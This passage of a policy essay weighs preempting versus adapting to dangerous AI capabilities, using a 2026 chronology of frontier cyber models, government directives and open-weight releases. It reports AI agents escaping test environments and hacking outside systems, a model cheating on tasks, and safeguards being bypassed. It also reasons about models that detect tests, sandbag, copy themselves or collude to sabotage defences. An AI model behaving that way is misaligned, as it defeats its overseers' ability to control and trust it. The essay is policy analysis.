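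The threshold is better suited to holding back large Chinese developers than to stopping every dangerous project. At 40% of their peak speed, 760 H100s would perform 10^24 operations in 38 days. A customer could also rent from several unconnected data centres, or hide who owns it. The new control on remote access does not apply to a dangerous project based in, say, Britain or the United States.

### How much of the window has closed

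Smuggling has already given China a great deal of computing power that the United States tried to deny it. Hidden training is a smaller problem so far. A secret run of 10^26 operations would need thousands of sites and billions of dollars, so probably only a few states and very large companies could do it.

Training over the internet is growing about 20-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, training runs would grow from the size of the Covenant run to 10^26 operations in less than two years. Epoch AI considers decentralised training at frontier scale technically feasible, but doubts that the developers pursuing it will assemble enough computing power this decade.

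Secret training could become easier sooner as compute requirements fall. If the compute needed to match a model that takes 10^26 operations today falls sixfold a year, a hidden project would need 10^25 operations after 1.3 years and 10^24 after 2.6. On Rahman's figures, the number of sites needed would drop from 4,706 to 34 and then to two. Small developers may not get the full saving, which would delay these dates. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training keeps scaling, frontier runs could become hard to detect physically within a decade. Detection could fail several years earlier for a fixed level of ability, while the newest frontier models still need data centres visible from space.

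## Whether danger becomes evident while action is still possible

According to the fifth premise, the evidence may persuade a government (date *E*) only after coercion has stopped being feasible (date *C*). Even evidence that arrives before *C* may come too late, because the government then needs some time, *D*, to decide and to carry out its decision. The usable time is

*U* = *C* − *E* − *D*.

Suppose a government needs two months to act and will lose its chance at the start of August. If the evidence convinces it at the start of March, it has three months to spare. If it waits for proof that arrives only at the start of July, it will be a month too late to act. The government may not realise this, because the date when the chance closes is usually clear only in hindsight.

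### How secrecy and incidents change the usable time

Counting days from when the first model acquires the ability makes the formula easier to use. If convincing evidence appears on day *V* and the first copy beyond anyone's control appears on day *L*, then *U* = *L* − *V* − *D*.

*L* is the lag between leader and follower. Adler (2025), in *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?*, treats the announcement of a powerful model as a sign that others are close behind. DeepSeek roughly matched OpenAI's o1 about four months after OpenAI previewed it. But Adler, who used to lead dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, notes a rumour that the company had something like o1 for months before the preview. Another company might also be using an equally capable model in secret. Outsiders therefore cannot measure *L* or *V* with much confidence.

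Secrecy affects both the followers' lag and *V*. If a company hides a new model for *S* days, followers cannot distil it, so their lag grows by some fraction *f* of *S*. Outsiders see no evidence during that time, so *V* grows by the whole of *S*. The usable time therefore falls by (1 − *f*)*S*. With six months of secrecy and *f* at one half, a government loses three months of usable time. If the company privately shows the government its test results at once, *V* doesn't grow, and the government gains three months instead.

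Under a voluntary system, companies don't have to share such results. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, worry that executives who find dangerous biological abilities in their next model might hesitate to tell a government that could respond with a ban. Regulators would then act on partial information, unaware of what developers had hidden.

A visible incident brings *E* forward if somebody reports it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and independent researchers disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked into outside systems, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). Leicht observes in *Locked Down* that the most alarming evidence is coming from the most safety-conscious organisations because, for now, they have access to the most dangerous models. This helps evidence emerge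 before the capability spreads, but a more careless or secretive leader could create the same danger without warning anyone.

### From Mythos Preview to the June orders

The events of 2026 make it possible to put dates into the formula for one capability, building exploits. An exploit is a working attack that uses a software flaw. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, describe it in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Anthropic gave access only to selected defenders, who used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

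Outside confirmation came the same month, when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a clear step up from earlier models. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulation had no active defenders, so this did not prove that the model could break into a well-guarded company.

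More precise measurement took longer. Anthropic found that no public benchmark for exploits was hard enough to capture what the model could do, so researchers had to build new ones. Meanwhile, The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* described two studies in which small open models reproduced most of the vulnerability analyses Anthropic had showcased. Analysing a flaw is easier than finding it unaided and turning it into a working attack, but the studies could reasonably have confused a sceptical official. As late as 11 June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and concluded that the jump in capability was large.

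The American government changed course several times. Companies with early access warned that the model could undermine critical infrastructure, and Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, proposed that developers should have to prove their models safe before release, as drug makers do. According to Leicht, small banks' worries about cybersecurity drew in the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. After resistance from people close to Silicon Valley, the executive order of 2 June set up only a voluntary process for sharing models with the government before release.

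Anthropic released Mythos 5 a week later, along with Fable 5, a version with stronger safeguards for general use. On Friday 12 June, at 5:21pm in Washington, the company received a Commerce Department directive barring all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it could comply only by shutting off both models for every customer. Willison (2026), a programmer, had a script sending Fable 5 a message every minute that evening, and the first failure came at 9:59pm, less than five hours after the directive arrived.

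The government and Anthropic disagreed about the evidence. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround in Fable 5 that opened up the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow workaround, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It said other models on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. The dispute was hard for outsiders to judge because the government did not publish the directive, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes.

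The administration also told OpenAI to hold back its GPT-5.6 models for fear of similar risks. On 26 June officials let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. At the end of the month they lifted the restrictions on both companies. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic had by then added more safeguards. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

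### When open-weight models caught up

On 16 June, while both Anthropic models were still unavailable, Zhipu released the weights of GLM-5.2. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged its cyber abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reached the same conclusion for short tasks, but on longer simulated attacks GLM-5.2 only matched a model from the previous November. Neither assessment rated it equal to Mythos Preview. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, was also well below the best American models at exploits, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

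GLM-5.3 came much closer. Zhipu announced it on 14 August, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. On that schedule, the weights came out around 28 August. Fasano and colleagues found that the model, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete exploits, and that simple techniques bypassed its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

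Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in portraying its models as dangerous. But in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) also accepts that GLM-5.3 crossed the Mythos threshold, although he thinks people exaggerated the danger of crossing it.

Other tests are less clear. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result it had recorded for an open model but still behind the leading models. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models from six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's cyber index. Six to seven months before August is January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 had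 therefore probably matched Mythos Preview at building exploits by late August, but perhaps not across all cyber skills.

### The usable time in 2026

If *C* is 28 August, the time available depends mostly on what sort of evidence a government demands. The last column of this table shows the time from each piece of evidence to that date, before subtracting *D*.

| Evidence that convinces the government | Date | Days until 28 August |
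|---|---|---|
| The developer's own announcement | 7 April | 143 |
| AISI's tests | April | at least 120 |
| Reports of the workaround in Fable 5 | by 12 June | 77 |
| CAISI's published assessment of GLM-5.3 | 17 September | −20 |
| A visible surge in serious vulnerabilities | late October | about −55 |

The last row refers to what some called "Black October", when companies and researchers disclosed a rush of critical flaws in widely used software. A few weeks earlier, Lambert had seen little public evidence that GLM-5.3 had changed much. He remains unsure how much harm will follow and doesn't trace the October flaws to that model specifically. Many of the disclosures came from people trying to fix software. Still, a government that had waited for publicly visible evidence would have been about eight weeks late, even if it could have acted instantly.

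*D* was brief when the order went to an American company. The directive came three days after the release of Mythos 5, and the shutdown followed less than five hours later. S&P Global (2026) reports that the Commerce Department skipped the usual consultation between agencies and that a senior official told Congress none was required. Counting from the announcement of Mythos Preview, however, the government took 66 days to use force of law, which would have left 77 of the original 143 days.

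In April, an official trying to predict *C* would probably have chosen too late a date. AISI's tests of open-weight models from 2025 had put them 6 to 10 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. Counting from 7 April, that lag puts *C* between October 2026 and February 2027, at least 40 days after the likely release of GLM-5.3's weights. By July AISI had narrowed its estimate to 4 to 7 months, but warned that this did not predict whether open models would repeat the leap made by Mythos Preview. In August an open model appears to have done so, at least for exploits.

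If Barry's index is the better guide, *C* came later, in October or early November, six to seven months after 7 April. The government would then have gained 40 to 71 days, and CAISI's September assessment would have arrived in time. Even so, the choice of evidence would matter more than the uncertainty about *C*, since the first and last rows of the table are almost 200 days apart.

### What the June directive could reach

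Anthropic was about the easiest target a government could have. It was an American company with a known address, it obeyed the directive while disputing it, and it could cut off every customer's access from its own computers. The episode is good evidence that a government can get a domestic company's closed model withdrawn within days.

The directive is much weaker evidence that a government can keep a capability out of every dangerous project. It did not cover Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, so other models could still build exploits. Anthropic also kept the weights of the two models that the directive suspended. Leicht and Phillips-Robins caution that some of the most serious risks may come from models that companies use internally, which controls on public release would miss.

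The Commerce Department also had no authority to order Zhipu to withhold GLM-5.3. Even if officials had started work on a harsher measure the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, they would have had only 143 days to agree on it and put it into effect. Preventing Zhipu itself from gaining the ability would have required even faster action, because the company had a working model by 14 August.

How much evidence a government needs also depends on what it intends to do. In June officials acted on evidence that Anthropic considered thin, which counts against the assumption that governments will wait for clear proof. But they could reverse the order, and did so within three weeks. Leaders would presumably want much stronger evidence before risking a missile strike on a foreign data centre, which cannot be undone. The harsher measures that might work abroad therefore have a later *E*, and usually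 a longer *D*, than an order at home. This leaves the least time to act against the projects that are hardest to stop, even though strikes delay a project most when they come early.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models broke into a harder simulated network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models the government had held back in June, never did. AISI had not deliberately planted a route into the network, and it switched off the models' safeguards for the test. If open-weight models follow 4 to 7 months after publication, they will have the same ability between April and July 2027, or sooner if the lag is counted from GPT-6 Astra's release.

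The June episode could make evidence of danger emerge earlier or later next time. Leicht thinks no sensible developer will again release a frontier model without consulting the government, which should let officials see dangerous abilities sooner. But a developer that expects a clumsy ban has a reason to search less thoroughly for dangerous abilities, or to say less about them.

### Evidence about biology and loss of control

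A model's skill at cyberattacks is unusually easy to demonstrate. A researcher can ask it to attack a piece of software, see whether the attack works and repeat the test without hurting anyone. Its ability to help with biological weapons is harder to test, because nobody can safely ask a volunteer to make and release a pathogen with its help. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said only that it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with ordinary scientific training to obtain and use biological weapons.

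Adler took this as a warning that widely available models with the same ability would follow, but acknowledged that Anthropic might be mistaken, since obtaining laboratory materials could be harder than expected. *E* is very early if a government acts on a danger it cannot rule out, but may not come until an attack if the government demands proof.

Loss of control, in which an AI system pursues aims its operators did not choose and they can no longer stop it, is even harder to demonstrate. Cyber tests measure what a model can do, but this danger also depends on what it would do with a real opportunity. The incidents of 2026 are suggestive but ambiguous. An internal OpenAI model broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to cheat on a cybersecurity task. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in tests covered by *Open-weight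 AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). A model might behave this way because training rewarded high scores and did too little to discourage cheating, or because it would evade human control whenever that served its aims.

An ambiguous incident may leave officials far from sure whether a model is dangerous. Suppose, using invented numbers, that they think there is a 10% chance that a model would try to escape human control if it could. They expect an incident like the attack on Hugging Face from half of the models that would try to escape, and from a fifth of models that merely cheat on tests. After seeing one such incident, they should raise their estimate from 10% to about 22%. That might justify an inspection or a pause at home, but few governments would risk a war over it.

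A system that hides its intentions causes a different problem. Suppose that 99% of harmless models and 20% of dangerous ones pass a safety test. A pass should lower the officials' estimate from 10% to about 2%. If dangerous models can recognise the test and so pass it 90% of the time, a pass should lower the estimate only to about 9%. More tests of the same kind would add little if the model recognised those too. *E* might then not come until the system acted openly, and by then it might have copied itself to computers its operators did not control and be out of the government's reach.

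Governments could avoid some of this difficulty by acting on ability alone, without waiting to learn what a system intends. Cyber skill is useful evidence because a model that cannot break into computers has fewer ways to escape. But many harmless models would have the same skill, so this policy would produce more false alarms. A model could also hide some of its ability by deliberately doing badly on the tests.

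## The case for giving up on preemption

If convincing evidence of danger tends to arrive after coercion has stopped working, governments might do better to prepare for the spread of dangerous capabilities than to try to stop it. Money and political effort spent on coercion are more likely to go to waste when the time for it is short.

### Using the lag to prepare

The lag between the best models and the ones anyone can download lets defenders see in advance what attackers will be able to do. Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls this lag an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Toner was answering Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who want to keep models that terrorists could misuse from spreading at all.

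Toner compares a permanent ban to nuclear controls in an imaginary world where bombs need less and less uranium. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. AI capabilities similarly get cheaper once somebody has developed them, so the ban would become more intrusive and less effective every year.

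A government can lengthen the buffer by temporarily delaying open releases, or by testing and forecasting well enough to learn earlier which capabilities are coming. Toner suggests using the time to train the operators of critical infrastructure and to use the best models to build new defensive software. Against biological attacks, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines that work against many pathogens.

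A government that adapts instead of using coercion no longer has to reach every developer, but it still faces a deadline and may need much more time. Anthropic could obey the June directive within hours, while replacing old software in thousands of hospitals could take years.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes AI harm as a sequence of steps. Somebody develops a capability, it spreads, and somebody uses it dangerously. That use causes an initial harm, which then has wider effects. Preemption tries to stop the capability from being developed or spreading, while adaptation addresses the later steps.

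For an attack on a power grid, "avoidance" means discouraging or obstructing attackers, for example through international agreements to track and prosecute them. "Defence" means fixing the grid's software so that attacks fail. "Remedy" means limiting the damage when an attack succeeds, with backup generators in hospitals and drills for restarting the grid.

These measures multiply each other's effects, so none of them has to be close to perfect. Suppose attackers make 40 attempts a year, a tenth of them succeed, and each success costs $50 million. The expected damage is $200 million a year. Halving the number of attempts, the success rate and the cost of each success would reduce it to $25 million.

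Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to controls on AI models. They also warn that adaptation can be slow, as when governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely known.

### Why restrictions might do harm

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists, object to restrictions more strongly in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They consider nonproliferation, meaning any attempt to limit who can obtain powerful AI, unenforceable because too many people already know how to build capable models and a state can easily afford to train one. They also consider it brittle because a society that relies on restrictions may neglect its other defences and be unprepared when somebody leaks a model's weights.

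Concentrating the market also creates a security weakness. If thousands of products depend on the same few models, attackers can exploit one flaw in all of them, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines running Windows. Under restrictions, only researchers employed by a few companies would have the deep access to models that some safety research requires.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) argues that nonproliferation buys a few months at most. To gain more time, governments would have to restrict open-weight models and decide which new models companies could release. The essay considers an intervention more "extraordinary" if it acts before harm has happened, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal procedures. The June directive to Anthropic was quite extraordinary by that standard, since it restricted a developer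 to prevent future misuse by others and bypassed the usual consultation.

Narayanan and Kapoor point to fuzzers as a precedent for living with dangerous tools. Fuzzers bombard software with unexpected inputs until something breaks, and they have long found flaws on a scale no human could match. They are free to download, and defenders have made them a standard way to improve security. But a fuzzer only finds flaws, whereas Mythos Preview could also turn them into working attacks, so the precedent may be too reassuring.

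Proponents of giving up on preemption concede that the American government has done little to build resilience. Building it requires new laws, funding and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few companies without Congress. This explains the appeal of restrictions but weakens the case for abandoning them, because adaptation protects nobody if governments never carry it out.

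Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, worries more about who would control the restrictions. *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) proposes speeding up technologies that favour defence and don't require trust in the people in charge. Buterin thinks militaries are the most likely to create a catastrophic superintelligence, and expects governments to exempt them from any safety rules. One of his proposals would make the owners of equipment liable if an AI hacked it and used it to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a reason to secure it no matter who had built the AI.

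### How much adaptation has to achieve

All these proposals assume that adaptation can succeed against the capability in question, but the failure of preemption doesn't imply that it can.

Suppose a capability would do harm *H* if it reached an unprepared society. Preemption has a probability *p* of keeping the capability from spreading, and adaptation would reduce the harm by a fraction *a*. A government that puts all its effort into preemption faces an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*H*, and one that puts all its effort into adaptation faces (1 − *a*)*H*. Leaving aside the damage that coercion might do, adaptation is better if *a* is greater than *p*.

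If a government has an independent 95% chance of stopping each of three projects, adaptation is the better choice only if it would prevent more than about 86% of the harm. With fifty projects, that threshold falls to about 8%. The case for switching to adaptation therefore grows stronger as developers multiply. However, adaptation could be the better policy against fifty projects while preventing only a tenth of the harm, leaving people to suffer the other nine-tenths.

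### Cyberattacks and the defenders' window

Adaptation looks most promising against cyberattacks. In August 2026, shortly before the expected release of GLM-5.3's weights, OpenAI president Brockman's *The Defender's Window* urged organisations to use the best available models to find and fix their security flaws before attackers found them. OpenAI had already begun restricting its strongest cyber capabilities to trusted defenders.

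Brockman recommends starting with systems that face the internet and those that handle logins or sensitive data. An AI agent looks for flaws, checks which ones an attacker could exploit, writes a fix and tests that the attack no longer works. A person reviews any change with serious consequences. When Brockman tried this on a personal website, the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them in an hour.

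Hospital systems are harder to fix than a personal website. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter with many corporate supporters, asks AI companies and governments to give under-resourced services money and hands-on help. If an operator cannot patch a machine without interrupting an essential service, the letter recommends protecting the machine another way. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* recommends that the US government act as a clearinghouse that decides which flaws are most urgent. OpenAI sells some of the tools it recommends, though Brockman suggests considering competitors' products too.

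Defenders have put some of the time to use. According to the security expert Schneier (2026), Microsoft fixed a record 570 vulnerabilities in July, about 620 in August and about 972 in September, including 112 critical ones. But a patch protects only the computers whose owners install it, and attackers can study it to learn where the flaw was.

Mythos Preview appeared 143 days before the likely release of GLM-5.3's weights. If defenders needed 30 days to find a flaw and 20 to write and test a patch, users had 93 days to install it. A web browser that updates itself would easily meet that deadline, but a water utility that can shut down its control system only once a year might miss it by months.

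Adaptation can help a great deal even if it doesn't protect everyone. Defenders can repair a flaw permanently, and organisations can often recover from an attack. Defenders can also keep using stronger models than most attackers have, as long as leading companies give them early access.

### Engineered pathogens

Someone with a model's instructions for a biological attack still needs materials, equipment and practical skill to carry it out. Narayanan and Kapoor want to strengthen controls at these later steps. In September 2026, Lehane announced OpenAI's support for a California bill that would make gene-synthesis companies follow federal screening standards (*The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, 2026). The bill also covers manufacturers of benchtop synthesis machines, which buyers could otherwise use to bypass those companies.

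If an attacker got past these controls, a society could still contain the outbreak. Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 in which pocket devices detect the virus in the air and laboratories everywhere can make an open-source vaccine. Widespread air filtering has already slowed transmission, and about 60% of people wear masks when the virus is nearby and stay home if they test positive. Together these measures end the pandemic within two months.

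As a hypothetical example, suppose each infected person would normally infect four others, filters halve that number, and 60% of people avoid infection entirely. Each case then leads to 4 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8 new ones, and the outbreak shrinks. If each infected person would normally infect twelve others, each case leads to 2.4 new ones under the same measures, and the outbreak keeps growing until people do more.

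Time is a bigger problem here than in cybersecurity. A software company can send a patch to millions of computers overnight, but somebody has to install an air filter in every building. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) replies to a scenario in which AI wipes out humanity but also makes cures for cancer and even ageing available by 2029. He argues that defenders in such a world would have extraordinary technology too. That technology would help only if they had built and distributed their defences before an attack.

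Adler draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same danger. Since nobody can enforce safeguards on a model that people run on their own computers, Adler wants the major powers to agree on which abilities AI may have, and cites chemical weapons bans as evidence that such agreements are possible.

### When one attacker is enough

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered how to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have kept the method secret for long or confiscated all the materials. Most people would never have built a bomb, but a few would have, and they could have destroyed many cities.

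Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that some level of technology will almost certainly devastate civilisation unless governments become far better at policing individuals or cooperating with each other. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a halving of the world economy for more than a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. The economist Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too much on governance, in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*.

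If Bostrom is right, adaptation may fail for the same mathematical reason as preemption. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city given an easy way to do it, whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion people, that makes at least 8,000 potential attackers. If defences had an independent 99.9% chance of stopping each of them, about eight would still succeed. For a 90% chance of stopping them all, the defences would have to work 99.9987% of the time.

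Reducing the number of potential attackers would help surprisingly little. Nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation with a future technology. If every power of ten is equally likely, halving the number of willing attackers from 1,000 to 500 lowers the risk by only 10%, and halving it from a million lowers the risk by 5%. Bostrom suggests reductions of about this size.

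To stabilise such a world, Bostrom thinks states might need to monitor everyone continuously. For example, people could wear devices with cameras and microphones, and AI would check the recordings for suspicious behaviour. This would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of the world's income. A government that gave up on stopping a few dozen AI developers might therefore have to police billions of people, and Bostrom notes that it might have to build the surveillance system before the dangerous technology arrived.

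Nobody has shown that AI will make pathogens as accessible as the easily made nuclear bomb that Bostrom imagined. A lack of materials and skill still limits attackers, and screening makes their task harder. But if those barriers fell and one release could cause a catastrophe, defences that worked most of the time would not be enough.

### Misaligned systems and the strategy-stealing assumption

Bernardi and colleagues include loss of control among their examples, but they discuss a gradual version, in which companies, governments and armies let AI make more and more decisions because it seems to make them better than people do. Limits on automation, careful audits and protection for whistleblowers could help here, but they would be less useful against a capable system that hides its aims and copies itself to other computers.

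Toner excludes AI takeover from the argument for adaptation buffers, because people have never had to adapt to machines more capable than themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that some of their proposals, including encouraging open releases, could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course. But a government that reversed its policy on open releases could not recall weights that people had already downloaded.

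Defenders might have to rely on AI systems of their own. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calls this need the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, but warns against using it as an excuse for recklessness (quoted in Willison, 2026). A reply to Buterin in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* argues that if the best systems were all misaligned and working together, they could sabotage the defensive technology that people asked them to build. Hundreds of competing AI companies might not prevent this, since they would probably train their models with similar methods and data.

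If most powerful systems are aligned, however, their operators may not need to strike first. Christiano (2019) considers this idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption*: people with aligned AI could copy whatever a misaligned system does to gain influence over the long-term future. With similar resources, they would gain about as much influence. They could first acquire things useful for almost any purpose, such as money and knowledge, and decide later how to use them.

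Suppose a misaligned system controls 1% of the world's resources and people with aligned systems control the rest. Those people can be divided into 99 groups, each as rich as the misaligned system. If every group can use the misaligned system's strategy equally well, all 100 parties have the same prospects, and each can expect to end up with 1% of the total influence. Humanity would keep its 99% without a pivotal act or a campaign against every rival project.

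The argument fails if making a system safe also makes it less effective. If aligned systems increased their resources by 50% a year while the misaligned system doubled its own each year, the misaligned system's share of the total would rise from 1% to half in 16 years.

It also fails if an attacker can destroy what it cannot capture. A misaligned system that could run its own power plants and factories might release a pathogen that killed everyone and left its computers running. Knowing how to make such a pathogen would not protect people from it. They could try to destroy the system first, but only if they knew it existed, and that would also be a form of preemption.

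Human preferences and mistakes create further exceptions. People spend resources on enjoying the present, while a misaligned system might save nearly everything for later. Christiano accepts that saving more could give the system a one-time advantage. People might also entrust their resources to a system that only appeared aligned.

Strategy-stealing is therefore a reason to tolerate some dangerous projects only if aligned systems already control most resources and no rival can win with a single surprise attack, such as releasing a pathogen. The first condition is unlikely to hold while everyone is still struggling to align their systems.

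### Combining restraint with adaptation

Most of these writers would keep some restrictions. Toner accepts short delays to open releases and supports chip export controls aimed at the frontier. Such controls cannot stop someone from running eight GPUs in a basement, but they can limit how many developers build clusters of hundreds of thousands of them. Narayanan and Kapoor consider chip controls a modest measure on which reasonable people can disagree, though they doubt the controls do much to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading.

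Lehane wants mandatory national safety rules for the handful of companies at the frontier, without turning them into a policy against open-weight models. Lehane also wants governments to agree on when development should slow or stop. The safety rules would not apply to smaller developers, but some of those developers could later reach the capability level at which the frontier companies first needed rules.

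Buterin generally distrusts central control but, if liability rules were not enough, would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years in an emergency. Industrial AI chips, but not consumer hardware, would need new approval every week from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The approval would apply to all such chips or none, so no government could switch off only its rivals' machines.

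How long such a pause could hold back a given capability depends on algorithmic progress. If compute requirements kept falling sixfold a year, a 99% cut in compute could hold the capability back for the full two years, but developers would make up for a 90% cut in 1.3 years. But existing chips without the approval mechanism would keep running, and the pause would not affect models people had already downloaded.

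Slowing the frontier can make adaptation easier even if every capability eventually spreads. Suppose a new dangerous capability appears every six months, and the same defenders need nine months to prepare for each one. After three years they will have prepared for four of the six, and the backlog will keep growing. If restrictions on the leading developers doubled the interval to a year, the defenders could finish preparing for each capability three months before the next one appeared.
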